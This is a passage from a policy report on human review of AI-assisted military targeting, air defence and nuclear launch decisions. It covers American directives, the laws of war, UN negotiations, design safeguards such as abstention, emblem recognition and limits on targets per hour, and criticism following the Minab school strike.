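One argument for a human veto on every use of force is that machines cannot bear legal responsibility. Just Security argues that soldiers must always be able to make the right decision whatever the software recommends, because otherwise nobody is answerable for a wrongful death. Showing that a veto also saves lives would require evidence that reviewers catch a worthwhile share of errors at the speed of real operations. The pathologists and cadets provide some evidence for this, since they usually resisted wrong advice when they could check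 it. The drone test is evidence against a veto that allows reviewers only a few seconds.

Others object that a person who can only nominally approve a strike gets the blame without having any control. The laboratory tests and the minute available to the Patriot crew are good evidence for the lack of control. Showing that such people get the blame would require cases in which officials punished operators for errors the operators could not have detected. The response to Minab is suggestive, because officials called the strike human error and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, but no public finding has blamed a particular reviewer.

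Just Security instead expects that nobody would be accountable. An operator who did not know about a system's hidden assumptions could not be fully to blame, and the system's designers and the leaders who chose it would probably escape responsibility too. Either outcome would weaken the legal argument for a veto, because signing off makes a person responsible only if they could have known better.

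A third group holds that well-tested automation would kill fewer people than human judgement does. The 2,000 incidents show a lot of room for improvement. To make the case, supporters would need to compare software and people on the same targets, under the conditions in which the weapon will operate, and count civilians killed as well as targets missed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that errors are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without an error. An enemy who changes tactics can make those cases out of date.

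Just Security argues that even a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is not good enough if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. This objection is about accountability, so it would apply even if the software saved lives. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reasonably reject it.

A useful trial would compare the software alone, people alone and people using the software. The drone test suggests that adding a rushed reviewer to good software could produce more errors than the software makes alone. The trial should also include mistakes at a realistic rate. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers who see a wrong answer in half the cases will catch a larger share of errors than they would in service.

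### Air defence, ground targeting and nuclear launch

How much human review helps depends on how long the reviewer can wait, what else the reviewer can check, and which kind of mistake is worse. All of these differ between the three uses.

In air defence, refusing to fire at a real missile can kill the people the weapon protects, so K may be close to 1 or below it. The crew may also have little to check except the display that contains the error. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time. But the safety of automatic fire depends on the label being correct, and in 2003 a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy jet. A person with a minute to decide can help if a second radar or a working identification signal provides independent evidence, but can add very little without it.

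Ground targeting usually allows more time for review, especially when the target is a building. A naval compound will still be there tomorrow, so refusing to strike it today does little harm, while a mistaken strike can kill a classroom of children. K is therefore high, and a reviewer is worth having even if they catch only a modest share of errors. But the reviewer needs information that did not come from the target record. At Minab, another officer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too. A moving rocket launcher is a harder case, because it may fire or disappear while the reviewer looks for more evidence.

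K is enormous for nuclear launch because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, while a country whose submarines would survive a first strike loses comparatively little by waiting. Even a reviewer who catches few false alarms and sometimes doubts a real one is therefore worth having. Leaders who believe they would lose most of their weapons by waiting may disagree, and some attacks from submarines might leave them no time for review.

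Human review of nuclear launch warnings is also the hardest kind to test. A military can replay thousands of recorded drone flights and count how many machine errors its analysts catch, but it has no recording of a large nuclear attack. It can only test with simulations, and officers who know they are in an exercise may decide differently than they would if they believed missiles were on the way.

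## Rules and designs that keep the decision with people

Human reviewers can stop a mistaken attack only if the weapon's design and the military's procedures give them enough time and information. Most government rules written for this purpose cover either the weapon or the leader who orders a nuclear launch, and few cover the software used to interpret sensor data.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

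The main American rule is a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The current public text took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 American government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term". The rule requires people to judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

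The directive is more specific about testing and displays. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get the operator's input. Displays must show the system's status clearly. At Dhahran, a display warning of the hours since the last restart would have done this.

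Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they select objects, not people, as targets. The Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption.

The directive covers only weapons, which appears to exclude software such as Maven that proposes targets but does not fire. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the review process to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can check little of this.

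The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Defense Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

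### The duty to verify a target

The law of war covers the decision to attack whether or not software helped make it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

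Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that routine use of fast targeting software could lower the standard for what counts as a "feasible" check. Suppose a headquarters has enough analysts to spend an hour on each of 100 targets. If it decides to strike 1,000 targets in the same period, it can spend only six minutes on each. A longer check is then impossible only because the headquarters chose to strike so many targets.

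Commanders can argue that the law lets them consider military needs, and that striking many targets at once may prevent a counterattack. That could justify checking some targets more briefly, but this defence is weaker if the military knew its records were unreliable.

Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on records known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than accidental. They cite a former American intelligence analyst who said in a documentary that analysts had repeatedly warned senior staff about old target records. If his account is right, commanders may have had reason to doubt the Minab entry. But it is one person's testimony, and it does not show what the commanders who approved the strike knew.

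### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

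The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

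Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Governments also disagree about the standard itself. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, compares several official phrases:

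| Source | Date | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| NATO principles | Revised July 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| British defence rules | November 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Joint statement by 42 states | September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" |

"Control" suggests that a person can still influence the attack after launching the weapon. "Judgment" can end when the person decides to launch it.

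The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest. Such rules could prevent a machine from attacking a person it has misidentified. But they would not necessarily cover a decision-support system that puts a school on a target list for an officer to approve.

### Nuclear pledges

In June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised to keep the country's nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. In a joint paper that July, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 has similar wording.

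The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence act for fiscal 2025, signed that December, also states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

Requiring a human to make the launch decision does not restrict the software that informs it. The 2022 wording covers more, because "informing" a decision includes the warning. But it does not define which actions are "critical" or specify whether an officer merely forwarding a program's assessment counts as human involvement.

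Russia has not joined either statement, and China has joined only the one with the United States. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it.

The rules differ in legal force and in how far outsiders can check them:

| Rule or statement | Legally binding? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
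|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Yes | Sometimes, after a strike |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Very little |
| November 2026 conference decision | No weapon rules yet | Nothing to check yet |
| American, British and French pledge | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement | No | No |
| American defence act for fiscal 2025 | It is law, but this part states a policy | Partly, by Congress |
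| General Assembly resolutions | No | No |

Nuclear pledges are especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a missile looks the same whether a person or a program approves its launch. Checking would require access to command software, which governments keep secret.

### What design measures could catch

A military can adopt safeguards without waiting for a treaty. Each works against some errors and not others, as earlier cases show:

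| Measure | Error it could have caught | Error it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with each sensor and viewing angle | The Air Force recogniser's drop to about 25 per cent | The outdated record at Minab |
| Declining to answer when unsure | A truck whose score is close to the threshold | The same Air Force recogniser, which was confident when wrong |
| Showing the image, its date and the date of the record | The walls and football pitch at Minab | The Belgrade embassy, which had no flags or seals visible from above |
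| Checking lists of schools and hospitals | The Minab school, if it was on the list | The Belgrade embassy, listed at its old address |
| Recognising protected emblems | A marked ambulance in a sharp colour image | The same ambulance in an infrared image |
| A second reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer | Some of the wrong colours in the drone test | Minab, if the reviewer used the same record |
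| A limit on targets per hour | Errors that reviewers miss in a rush | Belgrade, where three meetings did not catch the mistake |

An average test score can hide a failure in one set of conditions. Suppose software is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, and nine in ten test images show clear weather while the rest show snow. Its overall score is 88.5 per cent, far above its accuracy for a unit fighting in snow. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that commanders certify before deployment that a system works with local civilian conditions and aid organisations.

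**Declining to answer.** Software can pass its least certain cases to a person. Suppose it labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 60 wrong. If it declines to label the 100 with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 40 of the errors, 20 errors remain among the other 900. The error rate falls from 6 to 2.2 per cent, but someone has to examine the 100 vehicles. In air defence, declining to answer also means holding fire until the crew decides.

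A label or icon can hide data that contradict it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that the Vincennes's Aegis system marked the Iranian airliner with a fighter's icon, and that the crew fired despite data that did not fit a fighter. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew overruled it. On either account, a display needs to show the measurements behind a label, and the crew needs training in reading them.

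According to the analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years. A stricter safeguard would stop software from proposing any target whose last check was older than that. This might have stopped the Minab strike. It might also have blocked much of the target list on the first day of the war, since the analyst said staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the possible targets in Iran. Commanders would then have had to strike fewer targets or pay for more analysts beforehand.

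**Checking lists.** A comparison has to allow for location errors, because a target and a school at the same address may have slightly different coordinates in two databases. A wider search radius catches more of these matches but also flags more harmless coincidences. If protected sites are scattered at random, with d of them per square kilometre, the chance that at least one lies within r kilometres of a target is

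P = 1 − e^(−d × π × r²)

With one site per square kilometre, a 100-metre radius flags about 3 per cent of targets by chance, and a 500-metre radius flags 54 per cent. Accurate coordinates therefore allow this safeguard to use a smaller radius and flag far fewer targets by chance.

**Recognising emblems.** The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the law protects. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting software recognise them. It proposes a pass/fail test, which software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. The camera's resolution limits what such a test can achieve. If each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground, a cross two metres wide spans fewer than seven pixels, and each arm is about two pixels wide. An enemy could also illegally paint a cross on a launcher. The software should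 therefore refer a possible emblem to a person, who can look for other evidence.

A reviewer who sees the machine's label first may follow it, so a second reviewer can be shown only the image. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the first reviewer catches four. A second reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time would catch about five of the remaining six, but would also disagree with about 198 of the 990 correct labels. Someone would have to resolve each disagreement, and there may be time for that when the targets are buildings but not when missiles are in flight.

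**Limiting the number of targets.** A headquarters can set the limit from the time that a proper review takes:

targets per hour = reviewers on duty × 60 ÷ minutes per target

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of recent operations, or about 52 an hour. If one person took 30 minutes to review each target, 26 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. The Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would require 500 reviewers.

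Nuclear warning officers can't limit incoming missiles. They would gain time mainly if governments deployed their forces differently, such as by keeping missile submarines farther away.

### The argument from speed

Military planners object that every check takes time an enemy could use. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which remains unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

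A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This response is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

The same concern about delay appears in a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a weapon, and says legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

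The objection is strong for close defence. Suppose ten attack drones appear two kilometres away and fly at 40 metres per second. They arrive in 50 seconds, so an operator who takes 15 seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only three of them.

Woodcock and Dorsey reply that "friction is not inefficiency", because delay gives people time to doubt and verify. Their reply is strongest for targets that are not about to attack or move. American rules already exempt supervised close defence from senior review, so the drone example does little to justify faster approval of strikes on buildings.

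Speed can also make military operations less effective when it causes mistakes. Crootof cites research that found misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of them succeeded. This is evidence against assuming that protecting civilians must make missions less effective, though it does not prove that greater care caused the success.

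### Criticism after the Iran war

Crootof argues that the United States already had many of the safeguards it needed and abandoned them. The Pentagon wrote a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up new institutions under an August 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. She writes that it reversed all three steps under Hegseth. She blames this decision-making process more than AI for the strike on the Minab school.

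The timing supports her criticism but doesn't show that the cuts caused the strike. The outdated record predated the cuts, and although more staff would have made a check of that site more likely, nobody knows whether a full civilian-harm team would have done one.

AI oversight is also understaffed. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage. Even if the ten were a random sample, three in ten would be consistent with a true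 share of about 7 to 65 per cent.

The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to the same report.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Washington warned that human approval may not amount to control. They were concerned that AI could produce targets faster than people can verify them, leaving people to do little more than approve them, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, can hold hearings but can't pass laws. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty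 operations, according to Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

Limits set by suppliers have not filled the gap. According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The June 2026 presidential memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system the military depends on. A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its equipment during a war, but this requirement leaves the government itself responsible for enforcing limits.

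### Proposals in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The text approved by a Senate panel would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop an attack, fail-safe manual control and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. In October, the Center for American Progress also called for safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

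Record-keeping could be the most useful of these requirements for learning from mistakes. After a wrongful strike, investigators could check whether the software misread an image, used an old entry or gave a correct warning that someone ignored. Just Security has called on Congress to require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in any incident that harmed civilians, including those used only for decision support. That would cover systems such as Maven, which a rule limited to weapons could miss.
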